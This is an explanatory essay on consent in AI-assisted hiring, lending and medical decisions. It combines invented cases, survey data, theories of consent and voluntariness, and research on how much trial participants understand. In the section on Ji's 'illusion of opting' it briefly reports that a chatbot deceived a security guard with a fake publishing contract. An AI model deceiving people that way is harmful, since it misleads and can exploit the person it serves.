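# Meaningful consent when AI helps decide on jobs, loans and medical care

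## What is a person asked to accept when AI helps decide?

Employers, lenders and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to invite to an interview, what interest rate to charge and which scan a doctor should open first. An AI-mediated decision is a decision about a person in which the output of an AI system either settles the result or influences the human who settles it. The decision subject is the applicant, borrower or patient concerned. Organisations commonly ask decision subjects to agree to something by ticking a box or signing a form, and sometimes treat a person as having agreed because she continued to the next page. Whether that agreement is a genuine choice depends partly on what makes consent valid in general, which philosophers and legal scholars have long debated, and more basically on what the person agreed to.

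### How common the practice is

In the United States, the share of organisations using AI for human resources (HR) tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, according to surveys by SHRM, an association of HR professionals. SHRM surveyed 2,040 HR professionals in February 2025 and did not weight their answers to match the make-up of American employers. The 26% figure comes from a survey of 2,366 people a year earlier, and SHRM's *2024 Talent Trends* (2024) rounds it to one organisation in four.

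Many "HR tasks" don't involve decisions about anyone. In the 2025 survey, 43% of organisations used AI in HR, so the 51% reported as using it in recruiting must be a share of that group. The most common use was writing job descriptions (66%), while 44% screened résumés. If those figures are shares of the organisations using AI in recruiting, roughly one American organisation in ten was screening résumés with AI in early 2025. When SHRM asked again that December, 39% used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. The apparent fall from 43% may come from a different question and a different sample (SHRM gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another). Adoption of AI in HR differed more by organisation size, at 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% among those with fewer than 100.

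Newer figures for interviews are higher. Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, and 52% said they already used structured AI interviews (Human Resources Director, *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge*, 2026). Greenhouse also surveyed 2,832 active job seekers, of whom 48% had taken an AI-led interview in the past year (Human Resources Director, *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation*, 2026). The second result doesn't necessarily confirm the first, because a job seeker applies to many employers, so nearly half of job seekers could meet an AI interviewer even if far fewer than half of employers used one. British graduate recruiters reported less use of AI a year earlier. In a survey by the Institute of Student Employers, *How are employers using AI in early careers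 recruitment?* (2025), in-person interviews and group tasks remained fully human in 94–100% of cases, and AI-only systems appeared mostly in game-based assessments (15%).

None of these surveys covers lenders or hospitals, so their percentages should not be applied to either. Lending has the longer history. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, recounts that lenders once relied on written accounts of a borrower's creditworthiness, but that the firm Fair Isaac had begun giving points for items in a credit history by the 1960s, and scoring then largely replaced the written accounts. In medicine, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, already listed diagnosing diseases among the tasks for which society relied on AI, though this does not show how many patients are affected.

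### An applicant, a borrower and a patient

Three invented people will serve as examples from here on.

Anna has just left university and applies for a trainee post at an insurance company. When she uploads her CV, the company asks her to tick a box agreeing to "the processing of my personal data for recruitment purposes". It then emails her an invitation to a video interview with no interviewer. The email tells her only that a partner firm "uses technology to help evaluate responses", with a link to that firm's privacy policy. Anna records answers to five questions. Software transcribes them, scores the transcript against qualities that the recruiter has weighted in advance, and shows the result on a dashboard as green, amber or red. The recruiter starts with the candidates rated green. Anna is rated red, and four days later she receives a rejection. Nobody has told her the score or whether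 a person watched the recording, and nobody asked her whether software could do the scoring.

This use of AI is ordinary. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, spent much of 2025 talking to employers about such tools. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers use them mostly at the start of hiring, before an applicant deals with any human, and the uses include scoring transcribed video interviews. One company had around 10,000 applications for 100 places and gave a personality assessment to everyone who met the basic requirements. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes a process that ends much as Anna's does, in which the employer may reject an application that falls below a set threshold before a recruiter can review it.

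Ben is a self-employed courier who wants £6,000 for a newer van. An online lender asks him to connect his bank account so it can read a year of transactions, and his bank asks him to confirm. The lender states in one line of its terms that it uses "automated systems, including AI". He hears nothing more until the answer arrives a minute later.

Comparison with an older method makes it easier to follow what happens in that minute. Pasquale describes a very simple points system in which an applicant starts with 800 and loses 25 for each late payment or credit inquiry. Someone with two late payments and one inquiry scores 725 and can see why. A machine-learning lender instead starts with data on past borrowers. Pasquale imagines one that gathers 500 data points on each of 100,000 people, of whom 80,000 repaid on time, 10,000 paid late and 10,000 defaulted. The data include websites visited,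 groceries, music playlists and arrest records. The lender then tries to collect the same data about each new applicant and "cleans" them. For Pasquale's invented borrower, Alice, it deletes a record of fifty visits to a newspaper's website in one day as a probable browser glitch, because nobody in the training data had made more than twenty.

Ben's lender works in a similar way, but uses only bank transactions. It calculates figures such as days overdrawn and swings in income from a year of his transactions, removes an unusually large payment from a customer as a likely error, and compares the rest with past borrowers. The model puts him in a medium risk band. The lender had advertised 11% interest but offers him 24%. Ben needs the van, so he signs. The lender has asked for his data and his signature, but hasn't told him or asked him anything about the deleted payment, the comparison or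 the risk band.

Petra has had a cough for two months, and her doctor sends her for a chest scan. A member of staff explains the procedure and asks whether she is happy to go ahead. An AI tool then marks areas of the image that resemble disease and assigns an urgency score, which the hospital uses to order the queue of scans. A radiologist opens the scan with the marks already on it and writes a report. Petra's doctor rings to say that there is a small nodule, recommends a biopsy and explains the risks, and Petra signs a consent form. The hospital has asked for her consent to the scan and the biopsy but not to the use of the AI tool, which it discloses only in a paragraph on its website that she has never seen.

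### Three things a yes can cover

Data consent is agreement to the collection or use of one's personal data. Decision consent is agreement to be assessed or decided about with the help of AI. Both are separate from agreement to the outcome, which means accepting a job contract, a loan or a treatment.

| | Anna's employer | Ben's lender | Petra's hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of data | asks, with a tick-box | asks, through the bank connection | does not ask separately |
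| Assessment by AI | tells her, vaguely | tells him, in the terms | neither tells nor asks |
| Outcome | rejects her, so there is nothing to accept | asks him to sign at 24% | asks her to sign for a biopsy |

A person can reasonably agree to one of these and refuse another. Anna might be happy for the company to keep her recording as long as a recruiter watches it. Ben might accept the use of a model but prefer that it work from his credit file and not from a list of everything he bought last year. Petra might welcome a second reading of her image, even by AI, but object to the hospital sending it to the tool's maker to train the next version.

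In practice the agreements get confused, most often when data consent is treated as decision consent. Anna's tick-box concerned "processing", which could cover both storing her CV and rejecting her. The ICO's *Lawful basis* describes a similar, real case. An employer used behavioural assessments to choose candidates for interview and named consent as its legal ground. Its email and privacy notice made clear only that candidates were consenting to an assessment of some kind, not what information it collected or how the employer used it. The ICO concluded that the employer had not obtained valid consent. In another of the ICO's examples, an employer listed consent among its legal grounds in its internal records but left it out of the privacy policy and recruitment notice, the documents that an applicant might read.

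Ben's signature shows only that he preferred a loan at 24% to no loan, though the lender may take it to mean that he accepted how it set the rate. He may also be wrong about what the model was measuring. Pasquale points out that a lender can train a model to find people who repay or people who are profitable, and the two groups differ. Someone who borrows a little and pays a lot in interest and late fees can be worth more to the lender than most customers, even if he eventually defaults. Ben presumably thinks the lender was checking whether he could afford the repayments. If it was estimating his fees instead, even an explicit yes to "assessment by AI" would have been agreement to something he had not imagined.

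Petra's agreement to the scan is stretched in a third way, to cover whatever the hospital does to read it. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because patients do not normally approve each of a radiologist's instruments. Medical ethics and law have had to address directly whether an AI tool is just another instrument. Petra said yes to a scan and to a biopsy, but nobody asked her about the step in between.

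### Who decides, and whether anyone can know beforehand

A solely automated decision is one that an organisation makes with no meaningful human involvement. A decision is AI-assisted when a human makes it and the AI output only informs the choice. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after seeing an AI system's assessment of the customer's credit. The test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether someone can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it, not just whether a person takes part. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that people often fail to use such power because they lack time or skill, or because following the computer lets them avoid blame. The tendency to go along with a computer's advice is called automation bias.

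Organisations cannot be relied on to say whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO's *Introduction* reports that it contacted 37 employers, most of whom thought it unlikely that they were making such decisions. The ICO judged that 16 of the 37 probably were. It had picked employers that seemed likely to use these tools, so the proportion cannot be applied to employers in general. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said that they automated rejections entirely.

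Anna's dashboard shows how the mistake happens. In a case study the ICO uses, managers are trained to review every score, but in practice they concentrate on the green candidates and glance at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. So in the same hiring round, a green candidate gets a human decision and Anna gets an automated one. This is awkward for decision consent, because when the company invites Anna to the interview, it cannot truthfully tell her which kind of decision she will get. That depends on a score that does not exist yet.

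Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked job seekers to compare three arrangements: the AI decides alone, the AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, or the AI makes suggestions and a human decides. Under the second arrangement, the AI still decides alone for the applicants it screens out, even though the arrangement sounds like a compromise.

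Ben's loan was priced within a minute, so the decision was almost certainly solely automated. Petra's case is mixed. A radiologist reads her scan, so the diagnosis is AI-assisted as long as the radiologist looks beyond the tool's marks. But the tool's score alone determined her place in the queue.

### Telling, asking and saying nothing

Notice means telling a person that an organisation uses AI, without asking for agreement. Connecticut, for example, has required employers to give notice since October 2026 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). An accurate notice can still omit important information. The ICO found that candidates could generally tell that an automated tool was involved because it was an obvious part of the process, but most of the privacy information did not explain how the tool worked or what its output might lead to. Employers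 who believed that their software only supported decisions saw no reason to tell candidates that it was making decisions.

Consent can be opt-in, where AI is used only if the person agrees, or opt-out, where it is used unless the person objects. Under opt-in, Anna would go to a human interviewer unless she chose the software. Under opt-out, she would go to the software unless she asked for a human. The default, which is what happens to someone who makes no choice, matters a good deal because many people make none. Anna is currently offered neither opt-in nor opt-out. The software assesses every applicant, and she can avoid it only by giving up on the job.

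An opt-out also differs from human review, in which a person with the authority and information to change a decision reconsiders it. In their experiment, Wang and colleagues described the opt-out as a human option from the start and the review as human re-review after a rejection. Anna could opt out only if she knew about the software beforehand, but she could ask for a review without having known, as long as she realised there was something to contest.

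That realisation usually comes with an adverse decision, meaning a refusal or an offer on worse terms. Anna's rejection is one, and so is Ben's 24%, though he may not see it that way because he got the money. But if the tool had missed Petra's nodule and the radiologist had trusted it, she would have received an all-clear and had no reason to ask anyone to look again.

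## What makes a yes count as consent?

To scan Petra's chest, staff have to position her body and expose her to a small dose of radiation. Doing that without her agreement would wrong her, even if the scan were good for her health. Once she agrees, the same acts become permissible. Philosophers sometimes call this the "magic" of consent, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* associates with Heidi Hurd.

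Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, says that consent changes people's rights and the duties that match them. A person who consents gives up a claim against someone, takes on a new obligation, or does both. Consent is an act and not just a state of mind, though the act can consist of keeping quiet, as when nobody speaks after a chairperson asks for objections. It counts only if the person knows that she is consenting and to what, unless her ignorance is negligent. This is a problem for organisations that treat continuing to the next page as agreement. If Anna did not know that opening the interview link counted as agreeing to let software score her, and had no good reason to suspect it, she did not consent to the scoring.

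It also follows that consent is needed only where the person has a claim to give up. Petra clearly has a claim against strangers touching her. It is less obvious that Ben has a claim against a lender running his transactions through a model, because the lender could turn him down for many reasons without his permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for consent is a matter of degree, and in medicine it grows with the risk, the importance of the decision in the person's life and the practitioner's conflicts of interest, among other things. These factors apply fairly easily to jobs and loans. For example, a lender has a conflict of interest with Ben if its model selects profitable customers rather than reliable ones.

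### Authorising something and going along with it

Writers on medical ethics usually break informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) accept this as a list of elements but not as a definition. A doctor who needs an operation, for example, can give well-informed consent without anyone disclosing anything to her. They think the emphasis on disclosure comes from medical convention and malpractice law, since courts need a workable way to establish who is responsible for an injury. Many doctors have shared that emphasis. In a 1982 survey cited in *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995), only 26% of American physicians mentioned a patient's permission or agreement when they explained what "informed consent" meant to them.

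Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two different meanings. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. Authorising is more than agreeing. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal goes along with it but does not permit it, and patients often respond to doctors in the same way. Someone who authorises an act uses her own authority to give another person the right to perform it, and knowingly takes on some responsibility for what follows.

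The other is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules of an institution or legal system. Either kind can occur without the other. In one of their examples, nineteen-year-old Carol has thought for years about giving a kidney to her twin sister, and agrees to it after discussing it in detail with the transplant team. She lives in a state where nobody under twenty-one can consent to surgery, so she has authorised the operation autonomously but not effectively. A North Carolina statute allowed the reverse, because it made a signed form valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not.

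Anna's tick-box is an attempt at effective consent, but it may have failed, since the ICO rejected an employer's reliance on similarly vague consent to behavioural assessments. She has not authorised the scoring, because she doesn't know that she is giving anyone the right to do it. She followed the employer's procedure, much like the child in the principal's office.

Other things being equal, Faden and Beauchamp prefer consent rules that produce more autonomous authorisations, reject fewer genuine ones on technical grounds and accept fewer agreements that are not autonomous. They allow rules to depart from this ideal where following it would place a heavy strain on institutions or seriously harm patients' welfare, but anyone who defends a departure must justify it. They also expect doctors to keep making many routine, low-risk decisions without asking, which matters for Petra.

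They meant this analysis only for medicine and research, and they observe that people speak of "express written consent" instead in contracts and leases. Applying it to Anna and Ben is therefore a modest extension, because the difference between authorising something and going along with it doesn't depend on a medical setting. Competence also carries over easily. It means the ability to perform a particular task, so a person may be competent to agree to a simple procedure but not to a complicated and risky one. Anna, Ben and Petra are all competent adults, and the doubts about their agreement have other sources.

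### How much a person has to understand

Patients and research volunteers often misunderstand what they have agreed to. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, points out that if valid consent requires understanding, malpractice is widespread, and if no reform could ensure understanding, insisting on it would rule out valuable treatment and research.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), start from the norms that protect people whether or not anyone asks for their consent, such as those against assault, deceit and coercion. In their account, consent waives a particular norm for a particular purpose. A patient who agrees to surgery waives her claim that the surgeon not cut her, and keeps all her other claims. Being fully informed is impossible, and it isn't necessary for waiving one specific claim. Accounts of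 their view differ on how much information is necessary. Dougherty reads them as requiring successful communication, so that the patient understands whatever the doctor has a duty to disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them for the less demanding argument that patients need only ready access to the information in case they suspect abuse.

The idea of a waiver explains well why it is wrong to treat Anna's ticked box as consent to more than it covered. By ticking it, she waived whatever claim she had against the company using her personal data for recruitment. If she also had a claim to have a person consider her, she still has it.

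In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer (2011) reject the standard view that valid consent always requires substantial understanding. Many volunteers in clinical trials believe that a doctor will choose their treatment to suit them, when a fixed protocol governs it. Bioethicists call this the therapeutic misconception. If the standard view were right, much clinical research would be unethical, but most people who hold that view do not accept this conclusion.

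Miller and Wertheimer argue that consent is valid when the other party has treated the person fairly, and that fairness calls for more effort to secure understanding as the stakes rise. *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, a tribute to Wertheimer from the American research-ethics association PRIM&R, recounts two trials that they compare. In one, researchers randomly assign patients with depression to one of two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits. Despite a clear explanation, some patients still think that the doctor will pick the better treatment for them. Miller and Wertheimer regard these patients' consent as valid, because the mistake is unlikely to harm them and it would be disrespectful to turn them away. The other trial tests an experimental drug against a placebo. They regard the consent of patients who make the same mistake there as invalid,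 because those patients don't see a serious disadvantage of taking part. Fairness also protects researchers, who should not have to run rigorous comprehension tests for a low-risk study.

The fair-transaction account might appeal to an employer with 10,000 applicants, which can hardly quiz each of them on how the scoring works. But unlike the patients in the first trial, Anna and Ben have not received a clear explanation, so the account does not make their consent valid. The PRIM&R tribute also doubts that risk should settle everything, because people ought to know they are research subjects even when the research is safe. One could likewise argue that people ought to know when software is assessing them.

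Dougherty argues that if an organisation has a duty to help someone decide, and its failure to do so explains why she said yes, it cannot justify its conduct by pointing to her yes. For example, if officials dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian is hurt taking a short cut through the site, they can reply that she chose to walk there only if they had publicised the danger. The duty extends only to what the organisation can reasonably be expected to know. A researcher who gave patients radium could have warned them about radioactivity in 2000 but not in 1900. A lender may be unable to say exactly why its model put Ben in the medium risk band, but it knows which data it used and what it trained the model to predict.

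A person can also choose not to know. Dougherty thinks that people who tick a box without reading terms of reasonable length are responsible for their own ignorance. Ben skipped the terms, so he can't complain that he was unaware of the line about "automated systems, including AI". But he didn't choose to be ignorant of what the terms left out, because reading them would not have told him.

Anna's case is different because she wants the job and would probably have gone ahead with the interview even if the company had explained everything. If so, she did not agree because of the company's silence. Dougherty would still call the company negligent for taking the chance that the information mattered to her, but that negligence would not invalidate her consent. Any remaining objection to her consent would be about how free she was to refuse.

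### The applicant who needs the job

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers define coercion as, roughly, a threat that a person who refuses her consent will end up much worse off than she is "or should be". Suppose that only coercion, such as a robber's threat with a gun, makes a yes involuntary. Anna's employer apparently does not coerce her, since if she declines the software interview she is no worse off than before she applied. But if employers owe applicants consideration by a person, then dropping Anna for refusing the software makes her worse off than she should be, and the condition begins to look like a threat. On this view, whether her yes is voluntary therefore depends on what employers owe applicants.

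In Hyams's example, a man pushes another into a hole and then offers to lower a rope for a million pounds. Accepting would leave the victim better off than staying in the hole, but his agreement still seems worthless, because he should never have been there. Hyams adds that the reason for discounting such agreement can't be to protect people from their own poor judgement, since someone with few options may judge perfectly well which is best.

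The philosopher Serena Olsaretti sees coercion as one instance of a wider problem, non-voluntary choice. *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein, 2022) sets out her definition, under which a choice is non-voluntary exactly when a person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. The standard for what is acceptable is objective. Going without food or shelter is unacceptable, but a guest who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink still chooses it voluntarily. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti says that people can be held responsible for their choices only if those choices are voluntary in this sense.

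The word "because" is essential, as two of her examples show. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she stays because she would die on the way, so she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy's city has an impenetrable fence around it, but she stays because she likes it there, so she stays voluntarily.

Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, argues that whether a choice is voluntary depends partly on what the person believes. A bank manager who opens the safe at gunpoint acts non-voluntarily even if, unknown to her, the gun is empty. So a person needs both to have acceptable alternatives and to know about them. If Anna's employer would have given a human interview to anyone who asked, but never mentioned it, that option did not make her choice any more voluntary. Colburn also proposes that an alternative is unacceptable only if it involves a greater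 loss than a person could reasonably be expected to bear. It does not become unacceptable merely because another option is far better.

Whether Anna chose voluntarily therefore depends on facts about her that no employer can learn from a form. Losing this post would be a bearable disappointment if she has savings and other applications under way, but it might not be bearable if she cannot pay next month's rent. If she would have picked the software anyway, perhaps because she expects it to be fairer than a tired recruiter, she chose voluntarily even without an alternative, as Wendy did.

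Olsaretti's view has met serious objections. de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market*, objects that it allows people to be forced without anyone forcing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rich patient whose only alternative to a very unpleasant drug is death. If lack of a decent alternative ruled out voluntary consent, doctors could not legitimately treat her, which is absurd. Bornschein adds that if such choices were non-voluntary and only voluntary contracts were binding, no court could enforce a contract a very poor person made out of need. Lenders would then stop lending to the people who need the money most. Ben, who can't work without a van, might avoid a bad loan only because no one would lend to him.

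One way to answer these objections is to look at who limited the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Miller and Wertheimer think a lack of alternatives undermines consent only when the offer itself unfairly limits them. On this view, a patient whose disease leaves her few options can still consent to treatment, because the doctor did not give her the disease. In a reply that Bornschein quotes, Olsaretti similarly suggests that a forced choice may be unjust only if the other party intentionally and avoidably contributed to it. It is fine to guide a lost traveller out of the desert, but not to do so only if he agrees to ten years' work at subsistence wages. Bornschein is unconvinced, since the guide did not get the traveller lost.

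This approach helps with Anna's case if we separate her need for a job from the software interview. The employer is not to blame for her need, but it did make the interview a condition of being considered. If it could offer a human interview at a reasonable cost, it has needlessly removed an option she might have preferred. If it really can't interview thousands of people, the software is more like the unpleasant drug, an unwelcome part of the only help available. The two theories of voluntariness then disagree less about Anna than they first seem to, and much depends on whether the employer could have done otherwise.

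A yes may permit something without making the person who gave it answerable for it. Even if Anna had no acceptable alternative, her yes might permit the company to run its software on her recording, just as the dying patient's yes permits treatment. But the company could not necessarily answer a complaint about the scoring by saying that she had agreed to it. Olsaretti's account concerns responsibility, so it is probably most useful here for judging whether the company can give that answer.

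Lastly, a person may fear a penalty that nobody has threatened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient whose doctor invites him to join a study and who worries that his care will suffer if he declines. If the fear is well founded, the norm is to treat his consent as invalid. Many would say the same even if the doctor did nothing to cause the fear, because the doctor has so much more power. A job applicant could easily have a similar worry when an employer offers a choice between software and a recruiter.

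### A yes to a model that will change

A company may update its software after a person agrees to its use but before it assesses her, or rely on her agreement for years. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that consent becomes less valid as an AI system evolves away from what the person agreed to. They write mainly about data consent and generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or speech. For example, a voice actor who records audiobooks for a speech system may find that the resulting model can also produce hate speech in his voice. He also cannot easily withdraw his consent, because his recordings still influence the model unless the developer retrains it without them, which is expensive and may still leave traces.

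A person can agree to something without knowing exactly what it will be. In Dougherty's example, Taylor asks to surprise Cameron and Cameron says yes. The yes covers the sorts of thing Cameron implicitly had in mind, but not a punch, even though a punch would also be a surprise. Faden and Beauchamp likewise hold that people can authorise either a single procedure or a range of actions within general guidelines.

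So if Ben agreed to the lender's model "as updated from time to time", his consent would cover a version retrained on newer borrowers. If he had only imagined a check on whether he could repay, it would not cover a version that estimated how much he would pay in late fees. His consent is limited to the kind of assessment he agreed to, so an organisation that wants consent to last through updates has to describe that kind of assessment well enough for people to recognise a departure from it. Updates are a smaller problem for a single decision than Pistilli and Trevelin's argument might suggest, because they can't alter the score Anna has already received. They matter if the employer reuses her agreement to score her again, or if the partner firm trains its next model on her recording.

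### Whether AI leaves only the look of choice

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows the idea of "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when she faces a transformative and often irreversible choice as her own, aware of the alternatives it rules out. She can instead drift into a future through inertia and small steps, or undergo a conversion, in which something overrides her agency and gives her new values. Ji argues that AI systems can move people towards drift or conversion while keeping the outward signs of opting. The systems rank paths and make some futures look realistic or responsible, and a person who then accepts, applies or fails to appeal appears to have chosen.

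Ji's two opening examples do not quite establish this. In one, a chatbot promised a security guard in Guangdong a publishing contract for his poems, with a 100,000-yuan advance, and sent him to a meeting that never took place. He was deceived, and every theory of consent already addresses deception. In the other, a student chooses computer science because AI makes it look valuable, and AI then unsettles the market for junior programmers. That is bad luck in a changing economy, and no one was assessing him. Ji also holds that the illusion can arise even when people have plenty of options and feel no pressure, so it is hard to know what would show that a choice was free of it. Ji accepts that teachers, families and markets shape people's ambitions too, but replies that AI compresses a slow process of trial and revision into a ready-made path. The reply is plausible, but Ji offers no measurements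 to support it.

The argument is more about the direction of a life than about consent to be assessed, but the notion of drift fits Ben fairly well. Each step he took, from connecting his account to signing, looked voluntary, yet nobody asked him whether a model should set his interest rate. How often a person clicked "agree" is therefore weak evidence of decision consent. The remedy in Ben's case need not be as ambitious as Ji's proposals, which include having institutions repair the alternatives that AI-guided paths have closed off. It could start with the lender asking him whether a model should set his rate, at a point where he can say no.

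### Five tests

The theories differ, but between them they suggest five things to check about any particular yes to an AI-mediated decision:

1. **Told.** The organisation told the person that it would use AI, for what purpose and with what possible result.
2. **Understood what mattered.** She grasped the facts that could reasonably have changed her answer. She need not know how the model works.
3. **Acceptable alternative.** She could have said no without a loss that it would be unreasonable to expect her to bear, and she knew it.
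4. **No penalty.** Refusing would not have counted against her. An alternative can exist and still fail this test, for example if recruiters quietly favour applicants who accept the software.
5. **Could withdraw.** She could change her mind before the decision took effect, and stop later uses of her agreement.

No theory requires all of them in every case. The table compares the first four.

| | Told | Understood | Acceptable alternative | No penalty |
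|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous authorisation | only if she did not already know | yes, substantially | if others control her by removing it | if the penalty would control her |
| Waiver of specific norms | yes, or ready access to the facts | at least what she is waiving | not in itself | if the penalty is coercive |
| Fair transaction | yes, clearly | more as the stakes rise | if the offer unfairly removes it | if the penalty is unfair |
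| Only coercion defeats voluntariness | not addressed | not addressed | no | if it leaves her seriously worse off than she is or should be |
| Olsaretti on voluntariness | about her options | her options | yes, unless she would have agreed anyway | if it makes refusal unacceptable |

The right to withdraw has a separate justification. Research ethics lets participants leave a study at any point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this is because someone who could not leave would be under the researcher's arbitrary control, even if she had joined freely. The right is harder to apply to a decision that takes a minute. Ben can hardly withdraw from an assessment that is already over, though he could still stop the lender from using his transactions again.

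Anna's consent does badly on these tests. The company told her that technology would "help evaluate" her answers, but not that a red score could end her application without a proper human review, so she could not have understood this from what she received. She also could not refuse the software without penalty, because refusing would have ended her chance of getting the job. Whether she had an acceptable alternative depends on how badly she needed this job. She could have stopped the interview halfway only by giving up her application.

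Ben was told a little more, in a line he could have read. He did not understand what the model was estimating, and might have gone to another lender if he had. If other lenders would have considered him on his credit file, he had an alternative, perhaps a better one than a loan at 24%. If they all wanted his bank transactions, he could only choose whose model would score him. His freedom to turn down the 24% offer is relevant only to whether he consented to the loan.

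Petra did not consent under any of these tests, since nobody told her about the tool or gave her anything to refuse. Yet she may have the least reason to complain. If the tool is safe and the radiologist reads the whole image carefully, Faden and Beauchamp could count its use as a routine matter that a doctor may decide alone, in which case the hospital did not need her consent. That position is much harder to defend if the urgency score can push a sick patient to the back of the queue.

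## How much do patients understand of what they sign?

Before Petra's biopsy, her doctor explained the risks and she signed a consent form, but she may not have understood what she was agreeing to. Researchers have tested this kind of understanding for decades, mostly by questioning volunteers in clinical trials. On most points, a sizeable minority of the volunteers did not understand the trial they had joined, and on a few points nearly half did not.

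### Volunteers in clinical trials

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies of 135 groups of trial participants, some of them parents who had consented for their children. They estimated what proportion understood each of several facts, including these:

| Fact | Share who understood | 95% confidence interval |
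|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| Its risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

Randomisation means that chance decides which treatment a participant gets, and a placebo is a dummy treatment. Few people come across either idea outside research, which may be why participants understood them least. They understood their own rights best, but about a quarter still didn't know that they could leave the study.

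Understanding varies widely around these averages. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies in which understanding of randomisation ranged from 10% in an Argentine arthritis study to 96% among some candidates for an American HIV vaccine trial. Tam and colleagues found that people with less education were less likely to understand randomisation, placebos or the right to withdraw. Critically ill people were less likely to understand what kind of study they were in or to name a risk.

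Understanding did not improve over 30 years. Tam and colleagues suggest that people may already understand as much as they can, that trials may have become more complicated, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that the data may be too limited to show an improvement. The first explanation is hard to believe because better-written forms have raised scores in several experiments. PLOS ONE published an updated meta-analysis in 2024 but retracted it a year later (*Retraction*, 2025), so its figures are not safe to use.

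### Mistaking research for treatment

Some research participants mistakenly believe that a doctor will choose their treatment to suit them. This is called the therapeutic misconception, a term that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues introduced in 1982 in work on consent to psychiatric research.

According to Tam and colleagues, 62.4% of participants had no therapeutic misconception, so more than a third had one. But they define the term as not realising that the treatment might fail. A patient may realise this and still believe that her doctor chose the drug for her, so the figure for randomisation is probably closer to what Appelbaum had in mind.

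The misconception was more common in phase I trials, which test a drug's safety and dose on a small number of people, but participants in these trials were more likely than others to understand the risks. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a study of 50 American cancer patients. All of them knew they were taking part in research, but only 20% understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks.

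### Patients having ordinary treatment

Petra was not a research volunteer, and there is much less evidence about patients like her. All 14 studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed involved trials. The two reviewers expect patients in ordinary care to understand even less, because doctors take more trouble to explain a trial. That is plausible, but ordinary treatment is also easier to understand. It rarely involves randomisation or placebos, and a patient who thinks her doctor chose the treatment for her benefit is usually right.

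Norvill, Bent and colleagues (2024), in *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*, reviewed 21 studies of preprinted forms for particular procedures, which hospitals can use instead of a generic form that the doctor completes by hand. The preprinted forms were legible and listed more of the risks, but their effect on patients was less clear. In a randomised study of 100 heart bypass patients, 82% of those who received the specific form understood the risks, compared with 10% of those who received the generic one. But in a trial with 70 hip replacement patients, who were telephoned four weeks after surgery, recall of the risks was about equally poor in both groups (16% and 13%). Three in ten patients could not recall any risks.

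Many of these forms are also hard to read. In *Readability of Informed Consent Forms for Medical and Surgical Clinical Procedures*, García-Álvarez and García-Sánchez (2025) reviewed 26 studies covering 13,940 forms and reported that 76.3% had poor readability. They describe this figure as a share of the forms in one place and of the studies in another. The studies used formulas based mainly on the length of words and sentences. The best known, Flesch Reading Ease, runs from 0 to 100, and most adults can easily read a text that scores above 60. Such formulas can mislead, because a short word like "stent" may be harder than a long one like "hospital". Formulas designed for English also rate Spanish and Turkish forms as harder than formulas designed for those languages do. A poor score therefore suggests that patients may not understand a form, but it doesn't measure how many do.

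### Forgetting and not understanding

A hip surgery patient might weigh a risk carefully, accept it, and forget it once the operation has gone well. A test four weeks later would measure her memory, but her consent depends on what she understood when she gave it. This is a serious objection to much of the evidence, because most researchers tested what people remembered, and some waited years. Tam and colleagues found that the later the test, the fewer people could name a risk or understood the rules on confidentiality.

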